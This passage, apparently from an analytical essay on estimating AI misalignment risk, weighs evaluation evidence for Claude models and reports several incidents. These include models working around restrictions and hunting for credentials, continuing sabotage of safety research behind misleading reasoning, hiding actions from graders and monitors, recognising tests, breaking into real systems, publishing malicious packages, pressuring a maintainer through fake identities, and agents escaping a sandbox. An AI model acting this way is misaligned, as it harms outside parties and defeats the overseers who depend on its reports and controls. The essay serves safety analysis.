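Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview supports the first premise. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions, and wrote that the tendencies behind them did not appear to be completely absent from the final model. The evidence also supports part of the second premise. Reckless or destructive actions were uniquely rare, but they tended to have "more dramatic unwanted consequences" than those of less capable models.

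The third premise is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about quantities, and Anthropic has not published values for all four factors. The company separately assesses whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed, but it gives the final result as a verbal rating rather than a number.

The argument fails if any one factor changes enough. For the widely used new model, these are the values at which its expected harm would equal the old model's, with the other three left as they were:

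| Factor | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 3,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Rate of serious misaligned actions | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 960,000 |
| Average harm | 4 | 1.67 |
| Unmitigated fraction | 0.4 | 0.17 |

Better alignment could therefore solve the problem alone, but it would have to improve 9.6-fold rather than fourfold. Harm might also have a ceiling. If a model works only on copies of files in a sealed environment, the worst it can do is waste the work, however capable it is. With a ceiling below 1.67, the new model would be less risky than the old one even at three million uses.

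Real estimates would seldom be precise enough to separate 12 from 5. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for rare events with little historical data. The two totals in the example differ by a factor of only 2.4, so if the true value of p might be a third of its estimate, either total could be the larger one.

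### Why averages cannot simply be multiplied

The formula also has a trap in it. Suppose that 99 percent of a model's failures would do harm of 1, and safeguards let through a tenth of that harm. The other 1 percent would do harm of 100, and safeguards let through nine tenths. Averaged over failures, s is 1.99 and u is 0.108, and their product is about 0.21. But the harm that actually gets through is

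(0.99 × 1 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 100 × 0.9) = 0.999

or about 1.0 per failure, nearly five times as much.

The product of the averages is too low here because severity is higher where protection is weaker. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is zero if s and u are unrelated. It is negative if a developer puts its best safeguards where the most harm is possible, for example by requiring a person to approve any change to a live database. In that case, the product of the averages is too high.

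Defining u as the share of total potential harm that gets through, rather than as the average of each failure's share, avoids the error. In the example, potential harm averages 1.99 per failure and about 1.0 of that gets through, so u is about 0.5. A developer could truthfully report that its safeguards stop, on average, 89 percent of the potential harm in each failure, even though half of all potential harm gets through.

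Security analysts have argued about the same problem for years. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a formula that American agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, wrote that the formula leaves out correlations among its terms, which can reverse its rankings. When a critic dismissed their examples as too simple, they replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They wanted analysts to abandon the formula altogether, but that isn't necessary here, because an assessor can calculate N × p × s × u separately for each kind of situation and add up the results.

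Separate calculations also matter for p, because it varies widely between situations. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 AI agents and found that a tenth of the scenarios produced about 37 percent of the risky actions, and a fifth produced 63 percent. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug blocked it.

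A new model can fail less often than an old one at every kind of task and still fail more often overall, because people give it more hard tasks. For example, an old model might fail once in a million routine tasks and 100 times in a million hard ones. If 1 percent of its tasks are hard, its overall rate is about 2 failures per million. A new model might fail half as often at both kinds, but if people trust it enough that 10 percent of its tasks are hard, its overall rate is about 5.5 per million. Tests with a fixed set of tasks would show the improvement, but records of actual use would show a higher failure rate.

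The rate of misaligned actions can also depend on the safeguards. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in simulated dilemmas where they could either follow the rules or break them to serve their employer or keep themselves running. Runs ended in misconduct 64 percent of the time when the simulated system blocked forbidden actions outright, and 99 percent of the time when it gave only mild warnings and let them through. If models behave similarly in real use, relaxing a safeguard raises both u and p, and a calculation that updates only u will underestimate the effect.

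Total harm can also fall while the average failure becomes more severe. Suppose a model has nine failures that each cause 1 unit of harm and one that causes 10, for a total of 19. If training removes eight of the mild ones, the total falls to 11, but the average harm per failure rises from 1.9 to 5.5. The failures would then be rarer and more dramatic, which is how Anthropic described those of Mythos Preview. We can't tell from that description alone whether expected harm rose or fell.

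Anthropic's risk update raises the more worrying possibility that misaligned behaviour limited to certain contexts might appear in those that offer good opportunities for high-impact actions. Anthropic expects such coincidences to be rare but possible. Multiplying the average probability of failure (p) by its average severity (s) would not account for them.

### Expected harm, the chance of a disaster and the worst case

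Expected harm is only one way to rank models. People may care more about the chance of at least one disaster, or about how bad the worst case could be. Three more invented models show how far these can diverge:

| Model | What can go wrong in a year | Expected harm | Chance of losing 100 or more at once | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten failures, each doing harm of 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
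| B | A 1 in 1,000 chance of one failure doing harm of 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| C | A 1 in 100 chance of one failure doing harm of 100 | 1 | 1% | 100 |

Each of the three models could truthfully be called the riskiest, because A has the greatest expected harm, B has the worst possible outcome, and C is the most likely to cause a disaster.

The chance of at least one failure grows with use, but not in proportion to it. If every use carries the same independent probability p, the chance is

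1 − (1 − p)^N

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a more general version in which each request has its own probability of failure, and point out that low probabilities can compound with scale. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has about a 10 percent chance of happening at least once in 100,000 uses and a 63 percent chance in a million, and is almost certain to happen in ten million. Beyond that, more use barely raises the chance of at least one failure, but expected harm keeps growing.

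The right measure depends largely on whether people can recover from the harm. A company can budget for ten small losses a year. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "tail risk" for a low-probability risk with potentially large consequences, and they treat threats to humanity's survival as a separate case because nobody can tolerate even one such failure. Expected harm is a poor guide to such threats because it is the same for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 2,000 as for a certain loss of 2.

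Anthropic's April rating is mostly about rare, extreme harms. In its risk update, the company gives priority to misaligned actions that could greatly increase the likelihood of major harm from future, more powerful AI systems, for example by raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. An early version of Mythos Preview shut down evaluation jobs. Those shutdowns would count toward expected harm but add almost nothing directly to that kind of risk, so they matter to the rating mainly as evidence of how the model behaves.

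### Would a well-aligned model take more care when more is at stake?

Most people check an account number more carefully before sending their life savings than before paying for lunch. A well-aligned model might also take more care when more is at stake. If so, p would be lowest where s is highest, and multiplying the average p by a high s would overstate the expected harm.

How much this helps depends on how far p, the probability of failure per use, falls as the stakes rise. If the stakes rise tenfold and p falls tenfold, expected harm per use stays the same. If p only halves, expected harm rises fivefold. With equally good safeguards, high-stakes work is less dangerous than low-stakes work only if p falls by a larger factor than the stakes rise.

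Some evidence suggests that models do take more care when the stakes are higher. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents whose memory of past tasks rewarded them for pleasing users at the expense of safety. These agents behaved better in medicine and finance than in sales and customer service. The paper attributes this to the higher stakes, which seem to trigger safety training more strongly. Its evidence for this explanation is the reasons that one model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave for its actions, which may not be what drove its behaviour.

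Wang and colleagues tested the effect by varying the stakes in their dilemmas. Misconduct occurred in 88.2 percent of runs when the consequences were small fines or minor inconvenience, and in 70.3 percent when they included deaths or enormous losses. Higher stakes therefore reduced the probability of misconduct by only about a fifth. That reduction would offset the greater harm only if a death or a financial collapse were no more than 1.25 times as bad as a small fine. The absolute rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke misconduct and told the agent to put its employer's interests first. The small relative drop is more informative, although it may not hold for newer models.

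In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain sum and a gamble with even odds, and raised the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million. Four frontier models became more cautious as the sums grew. Claude Opus 5, for instance, would give up about 5 percent of the average payoff for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15 percent at the highest. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, hardly changed. So tests at low stakes can be a poor guide to behaviour at high stakes. But declining a gamble is quite different from respecting a restriction that hinders a task, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that their results may not predict how models act as agents.

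High-stakes work also tends to be long and complicated, which may counteract any extra care a model takes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varied randomly between attempts. The random share grew as the models reasoned and acted for longer, though this doesn't show that they made more errors. The finding suggests that many failures on long tasks don't come from a consistent policy, and such failures seem unlikely to become reliably rarer just because more is at stake.

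Even a model that takes the right amount of care can respond only to the stakes it perceives, so its caution gives little protection when it has been told there is no danger. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

The objection is therefore right that p can depend on s, but that is a reason to measure p at high stakes rather than assume it is low. An average from mostly low-stakes tests could overestimate p at high stakes if the model takes more care with important work, or underestimate it if important work brings more obstacles and more tempting shortcuts. Measuring this is difficult, partly because testers can't put real lives or infrastructure at risk to see what a model does.

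## What alignment tests measure and what they leave unknown

The broadest evidence that Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best aligned model comes from the company's automated behavioral audit, in which AI models test other AI models. Anthropic wrote about 1,150 short descriptions of situations, largely by hand, and gave each one to two "investigator" models, for about 2,300 sessions per tested model. An investigator plays the user, makes up the results of the tested model's actions and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some sessions the tested model works on a real but isolated computer, at times with copies of Anthropic's code. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen scales, such as deceiving the user, using tools recklessly or cooperating with misuse.

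Attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, and behaviours related to deception also fell by more than half. Mythos Preview refused no more harmless requests than Opus 4.6, so a general increase in refusals does not explain the drop in misuse.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that absolute scores in the audit depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. A model that shows half as much deception in the audit will therefore not necessarily deceive users half as much.

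Mythos Preview itself was one of the two investigators and also served as a judge. The other investigator was a version of Opus 4.6 with weaker guardrails. Anthropic checked whether the models favoured themselves and found no sign of it. There was no scale on which Mythos Preview looked significantly worse than an older model under one investigator and significantly better under the other. This is reassuring about favouritism, but less so about blind spots that both investigators might share, since the same company trained them.

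Two further tests measured destructive actions. In one, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, and it works under time pressure with nobody to ask. It should look for a safe solution without breaking anything or giving up too early. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3 percent of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5 percent, a significant improvement over all earlier models. Another model simulated the computer system, so no real system could be damaged.

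For the other test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before that action and let both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview chose a destructive step less often, although the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Both models did something destructive less than half the time, even though every original session had included a destructive action. A situation that led to a bad action once will often not do so again, which makes such failures hard to find by repeating a test a few times.

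Anthropic also measured how well the model follows its constitution. Mythos Preview scored higher than all the earlier models tested on 8 of 15 scales and roughly tied with the best of them on the other 7. In most of its low-scoring conversations, it was too cautious, for example refusing to write advertising for a legitimate financial product. Anthropic doesn't want this behavior, but it is hardly dangerous. A broad alignment score can therefore improve or worsen for reasons that have little to do with serious harm.

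### Where Mythos Preview did worse

Outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name, examined whether two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. They never saw either version begin sabotage unprompted. They then gave each version a record of work in which it appeared to have already committed small acts of sabotage, and checked whether it would continue.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
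|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Claude model | 4% |

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors often rely on that text. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its actions did not match its written reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6. If the 65 percent applies to the earlier version, about 8 percent of that version's runs combined sabotage with misleading reasoning. The figure for Opus 4.6 is less than 0.2 percent.

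Anthropic was disappointed but considered this a fairly narrow weakness. The testers agreed that their setup does not directly represent real use, because there a model would first have to begin the sabotage. They still thought it useful to know whether a model that finds sabotage in its own record will report and fix it or continue it.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview compete against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at running vending machines. The instructions were to maximise profit relative to the competitors, and only the most profitable agents would keep operating. Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than the others. It turned one competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery that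 the supplier had not billed. Anthropic expected the final version to behave at least modestly better because it scored higher in other tests of considerate behaviour, but Andon Labs did not test that version.

Mythos Preview's behavior improved broadly but not uniformly. It behaved better when it started from a clean record and an ordinary request, but worse in two situations that pushed it toward bad conduct.

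### Later models and other companies

Claude models released after April did not form a steady upward line.

| Model | System card | Result in Anthropic's alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Ahead of all earlier Claude models |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Slightly behind Mythos Preview and about level with Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Slightly ahead of Mythos 5.1, according to the September card |
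| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Slightly behind Opus 5 but ahead of Mythos 5 |

The June card also put Mythos 5 ahead of every other earlier Claude model, and Anthropic's launch announcement called its level of misaligned behaviour low. Opus 5 and Mythos Preview both rank above Mythos 5, so these rankings don't show which of the two is better aligned. Anthropic had also changed the test by September, expanding the audit to about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 sessions, with Mythos 5 as the judge.

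More capable models were sometimes better aligned, but not always. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than its more capable recent models. But Opus 5 did better on alignment than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.

A single ranking also hides differences that matter for risk. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5 and more often accepted unproven claims of permission. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit restrictions. On this evidence, someone worried about criminals would prefer Opus 5, but Mythos 5.1 might be preferable if the main concern is an agent overstepping its instructions.

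A safeguard can lower a measured alignment score. Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, passes some sensitive requests to older models. It scored slightly lower on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

Results that allow comparison between companies are much scarcer. The most direct come from Petri, a free tool published by Anthropic that can test any company's models. In April, Anthropic used it to run 362 investigations per model and had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score the results. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on measures of safety and healthy interaction with users. Using three companies' models as scorers reduces the chance of bias, but Anthropic still chose and ran the test. Petri's scenarios are also public, so they can end up in the training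 data of later models, which is why Anthropic keeps its internal scenarios secret.

Other companies' documents are hard to compare with Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as well aligned as its predecessors, but that doesn't show how it compares with Claude. He had earlier complained, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, that Google described its tests of Gemini 3 Pro only briefly and withheld many results, though he noted that Anthropic withheld some too. "Best aligned" is therefore well supported as a comparison among Claude models but only loosely supported across the industry.

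### Kinds of misalignment

Whether a test can reveal misalignment depends on the kind of misalignment. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines misalignment as a property of a single computation that a model carries out in a particular situation, and that property may not be visible. According to the definition, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution.

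This definition covers more than misaligned actions. A model would be misaligned under it if internal scheming influenced its answer, even if the answer looked harmless. Behavioural tests can miss such cases because they only measure the model's outputs.

The report then divides misalignment in several ways, which Mowshowitz paraphrases:

- **Known or unknown.** Misalignment is known if there is reason to think that it probably exists, in that form and to that degree. Otherwise it is unknown.
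- **Pervasive or context-dependent.** Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up during training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough that the developer could plausibly miss it.
- **Coherent or incoherent.** A model is coherently misaligned if its behaviour serves some goal or set of preferences that its developer does not want. Otherwise its misalignment is incoherent.

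Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes worked around restrictions that blocked a task. This misalignment was partly unknown at first, because Anthropic learned how serious it could be only when its staff used the model. It was also context-dependent, appearing mostly when something blocked the task. Anthropic considers it incoherent because the model seemed to be trying to finish whatever task it had rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

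Mowshowitz thinks context-dependent misalignment may be as dangerous as the pervasive kind, or more so, because the model might misbehave only when it is confident that it is not being trained or tested, or when it has enough leverage to gain a lot. Such a model would look fine until the worst possible moment.

He is right about the danger, since a narrow trigger makes misalignment rarer but not milder. The distinction still helps in judging evidence, because thousands of varied tests can show that pervasive misalignment is unlikely but miss a narrow trigger. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong analysis of the risk report, Anthropic's case against severe context-dependent misalignment follows the same steps as its case against the pervasive kind, but each step is weaker.

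### Why rare failures escape tests

Suppose a developer runs a model 100,000 times and sees no serious misaligned action. If the true rate of such actions is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^100,000. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100,000) ≈ 3 ÷ 100,000

or about 1 in 33,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. In 3 million uses, a rate of 1 in 33,000 would produce about 90 serious misaligned actions. The invented new model discussed earlier, with 3 million uses and a rate of 1 in 400,000, would produce 7.5.

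A clean record of this length also does little to distinguish a good model from a worse one. The hypothetical old model failed once in 100,000 uses, four times as often as the new one. It would still have a 37 percent chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure, compared with 78 percent for the new model. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 400,000 uses, a developer would need about 1.2 million runs without a failure.

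For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts but spread them over many questions. The main audit had 2,300 sessions. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in those sessions could still occur in about 1 session in 770. Many sessions contained several conversations, but these all explored the same scenario, so they strengthen the evidence only a little.

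Repeating the same scenarios is a particular problem when testing for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. If one in 1,000 situations reliably made a model misbehave, a random selection of 1,150 situations would contain no such trigger about 32 percent of the time. Running each of those situations 100 times instead of twice would not help, but testing more distinct situations would make finding a trigger more likely.

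However, testers deliberately look for situations that might tempt the model to misbehave. Serious failures should therefore be more common in tests than in ordinary use, which makes a clean result stronger evidence than the formula implies. This is a good reason to build hard tests, but it applies only to temptations the testers thought of. A clean result on those can't set an upper limit on the failure rate for others.

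In September, Anthropic discussed behaviours so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

### Short simulations and long working sessions

The calculation above assumes that tests resemble real use, an assumption that can fail badly, as it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use it in coding tools that act on the company's systems. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and recommended going ahead. Anthropic discovered the most concerning behaviours only afterwards, while monitoring internal use.

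Anthropic later examined why the review had missed them. Long working sessions are difficult to imitate, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts. The team had only a day, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures. Anthropic had also restricted the model to a small group of testers to keep it away from important systems while it was untested, but this reduced the variety of work it did and kept it out of the conditions in which it misbehaved.

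Anthropic has since made its tests more realistic. In some audit sessions the model now uses real software on isolated computers, and some scenarios continue actual sessions that went wrong. Continuing sessions in which an older model failed can make a new model look better than it is, because the new model may fail in different situations.

By September, Anthropic had listed seven possible blind spots in the audit, including very long sessions, work involving several AI agents, conversations in languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible unless the model breaks out of its isolated environment. It also warned that the model can recognize from flaws in a simulated environment that it is being tested.

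A broad audit can miss widespread behavior that a targeted test reveals. While reviewing the training of Mythos 5.1, researchers noticed that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and in effect rewarded it for guessing one. They then built a separate test using login screens that had not caused this problem in training. Every released Claude model they tried looked for a way in on every run. In about 20 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways to get around the login screen.

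A model can fail every time in one kind of situation and still have a very low average failure rate, if that situation is rare in the test set. The researchers found this failure by reading training records. Earlier checks of the practice tasks had used less capable models, which could not find some of the shortcuts.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, spoken or not, that it may be in a test. It matters because a model might behave better when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic had not applied this new method to earlier models, so the figure does not show whether evaluation awareness had increased.

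Anthropic considered 29 percent low enough that, together with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual cases. A rough calculation supports part of that view. If Mythos Preview behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and Opus 4.6 never suspected one, Mythos Preview's measured failure rate would be only 71 percent of its true rate. If that measured rate were half that of Opus 4.6, the true rate would be about 70 percent of Opus 4.6's (0.5 ÷ 0.71). The improvement would still be about 30 percent, down from the measured 50 percent.

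The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to suspect a test in every scenario, but there are signs that it is not. Mythos Preview openly said that it might be in a test mostly in scenarios that hinted at testing or were among the most extreme, such as one in which a more powerful misaligned AI had stolen the model from Anthropic. Testers use extreme scenarios to look for catastrophic behaviour. If the model recognises most of these as tests but few of the ordinary ones, the results may be accurate about everyday conduct but nearly uninformative about the extreme cases, which matter most.

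The 29 percent figure also does not measure how well the model can recognise a test when it tries. The outside testers who studied sabotage asked models to tell real work from imitations. Mythos Preview was right 78 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 76 percent and Sonnet 4.6 66 percent. Because the models were so good at this, the testers advised caution about their finding that Mythos Preview never started to sabotage research.

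In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because Claude Haiku 4.5's responses so often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic said in the model's card, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. In 2026 Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's responses referred to being tested significantly more than those of earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant awareness of being tested that was not always put into words.

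A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. This happened in one of the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, which US Rep. Casar's office discussed in a letter to Anthropic. According to the company's account, quoted in the letter, Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Good behaviour in realistic tests would not have prevented this, because the model misjudged where it was. Years of artificial tests may make that judgement harder.

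### Looking inside the model and watching it at work

One of developers' two main ways to check what ordinary tests miss is interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. If researchers can find the activity that corresponds to the model suspecting a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic included a version of Mythos Preview altered in this way in its 24-hour review and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Suppressing this activity addresses evaluation awareness more directly than making scenarios look more realistic. But it depends on having found the right activity, and it doesn't cover situations that the tests left out.

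Interpretability has also revealed problems that were not apparent from what the model wrote. When Anthropic examined cases of deceptive or overeager behaviour, it regularly found internal activity associated with rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation, even where the written reasoning gave no clear sign of it. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about how to keep a grader from noticing certain actions, and none of this appeared in its written reasoning. These findings show that interpretability can catch hidden misalignment and that reading a model's reasoning is not enough. A training error adds to this concern because it may have influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models write their reasoning.

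The other check is to monitor the model during real work inside the company, which provides far more transcripts than any test. In fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, Anthropic found clear attempts by early versions of Mythos Preview to cover up wrongdoing, and it found none by the final version. No feasible set of simulated tests could establish a rate that low.

Monitoring finds only what the monitor can detect, though, and Anthropic warned that cover-ups may be more common in other kinds of work. Monitoring also finds problems after they have happened, which is acceptable for a misplaced file but not for irreversible harm.

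Coverage is another weakness. Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest of the cybersecurity incidents went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz made a similar criticism when Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably notice serious misbehaviour. The incidents show that a company can hold evidence of a serious failure for months without looking at it. They took place during tests, however, and monitoring of everyday staff use may be better.

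More capable models may also be harder to monitor. In some tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than any other model at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that real monitoring may become less effective. It does not present either check as a solution, and wrote in its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

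### From the average to the rare case

A better average is stronger evidence of safety in rare, high-stakes cases if common and rare failures have the same causes. If a severe incident is an extreme form of everyday overeagerness, training that reduces overeagerness should prevent some severe incidents too. There is some evidence of this for Mythos Preview. Staff's clearest complaint about the final version was that it kept trying when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic saw this as a milder form of the earlier reckless behaviour. After the company adjusted training to address the reckless behaviour, the final version scored better on destructive actions, and Anthropic saw no more incidents of the same severity.

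Other tendencies did not improve together. Mythos Preview deceived users less than Opus 4.6 did but was more willing to continue sabotage, and Mythos 5.1 respected restrictions better than Opus 5 but was worse at resisting misuse. Since measured kinds of misalignment can move in opposite directions, we have no good reason to assume that an unmeasured kind improved along with the average.

A model's overall failure rate can also fall while its rare, catastrophic failures become more common. Suppose a model has minor failures in 1 percent of tests and catastrophic failures in 1 in 100,000. Its successor has half as many minor failures but ten times as many catastrophic ones. The total failure rate still falls from 1.001 percent to 0.51 percent, and a developer running a few thousand tests would probably see only the improvement.

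The April results therefore make it likely that Mythos Preview behaves better than Opus 4.6 in situations like those Anthropic tested, and they make severe pervasive misalignment less likely. They moderately support the view that Mythos Preview is less reckless under pressure, because Anthropic tested that directly and also watched for it in real work. They provide very little evidence about misalignment with a narrow trigger. A safer starting point for estimating the failure rate in high-stakes work is the highest rate that the relevant tests and monitoring cannot rule out, which may be many times higher than the observed rate. The estimate should not be made by halving Opus 4.6's rate.

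## How greater capability makes a failure more harmful

A more capable model can do more damage with a single misaligned action, which raises s, the average harm of a failure. Its methods can be harder for people and monitoring software to follow, which raises u, the share of harm that safeguards miss. But it may judge its situation better and so fail less often, which lowers p.

Real incidents are the best evidence about severity, because simulated failures do no actual harm. If a weaker model with the same tendency could have done the same harm, we learn something from the incident about the tendency, or about the access people gave the model, but little about the effect of capability.

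### Early versions of Mythos Preview

Some of the few dozen significant incidents in Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview required little skill. For example, ending other people's evaluation jobs required almost none. A much weaker model with the same permissions could have done it, and the owners would have lost the same work.

Anthropic also saw Mythos Preview use low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. A weaker model without the credentials it needed would more likely have got stuck.

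### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems all began as "capture the flag" exercises. In these, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The same outside company had built all four exercises, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

| Model | What happened | Known cost |
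|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into an unrelated system after losing contact with its target | Took credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted a user account |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its target shut down | Downloaded files and left a remote-control program behind |
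| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, a public repository for the Python programming language | 15 outside systems ran it, and the model entered one security company's live database |

A weaker model could probably have done much of this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the techniques as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. The early version of Opus 4.6 also did roughly as much harm as the research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5.

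Even an attack with simple methods can depend on capability. These models needed persistence, as the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its proper target before it found the real company. A model that gave up after an hour would have harmed nobody. Persistence on long tasks is one of the abilities that developers most want to improve.

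The Mythos 5 case depended more clearly on capability. The model needed about 1,400 actions to publish its package and overcame a series of registration obstacles. It even tried to get money. A weaker model would probably have stopped at one of those obstacles.

The damage could also have spread much further. Breaking into a company mainly harms that company and its customers, but software in a public repository can reach anyone who installs it. Mythos 5 entered the database of a security company it had no prior information about. The harm was modest largely because the 15 systems all seem to have belonged to security firms that examine new packages in isolation, and because PyPI removed the package within an hour.

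### Pressure on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own work in July 2026. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. It took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

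In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Because the attack failed, a weaker model could have produced the same outcome. It is more useful to compare how close each model would have come to succeeding. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

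Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a similar case that happened outside testing. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Both agents pressured someone who stood in the way of a task. Writing a nasty article takes no great capability, but Mythos 5 also researched its targets and kept up several false identities. A fairly weak model can have the same tendency, but a stronger one can run a more convincing campaign.

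### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR investigated at OpenAI for six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's findings that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 took part in the attack. Their apparent aim was to learn how the software that scored their test worked.

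The Claude models had reached the internet through a path that someone had left open, but OpenAI's models first had to find a flaw that nobody knew about. A weaker model that pursued a high score just as hard would not have got out, and Hugging Face would not have been harmed. The number of agents, which OpenAI chose, also mattered.

To separate a model's tendency to attack from its skill, Anthropic later simulated a simplified version of the attack in which every step was easy. None of the eight released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38 percent of runs. A model can therefore have the tendency to attack without the skill to escape a well-sealed environment.

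In these incidents, capability mattered most when the model had to get past a barrier to cause harm. Without a barrier, a weaker model could often have done nearly as much damage. A developer that relies on barriers should therefore expect the severity of failures to rise in jumps, as new models become able to cross barriers that stopped earlier ones.

### Why these rates do not carry over to ordinary use

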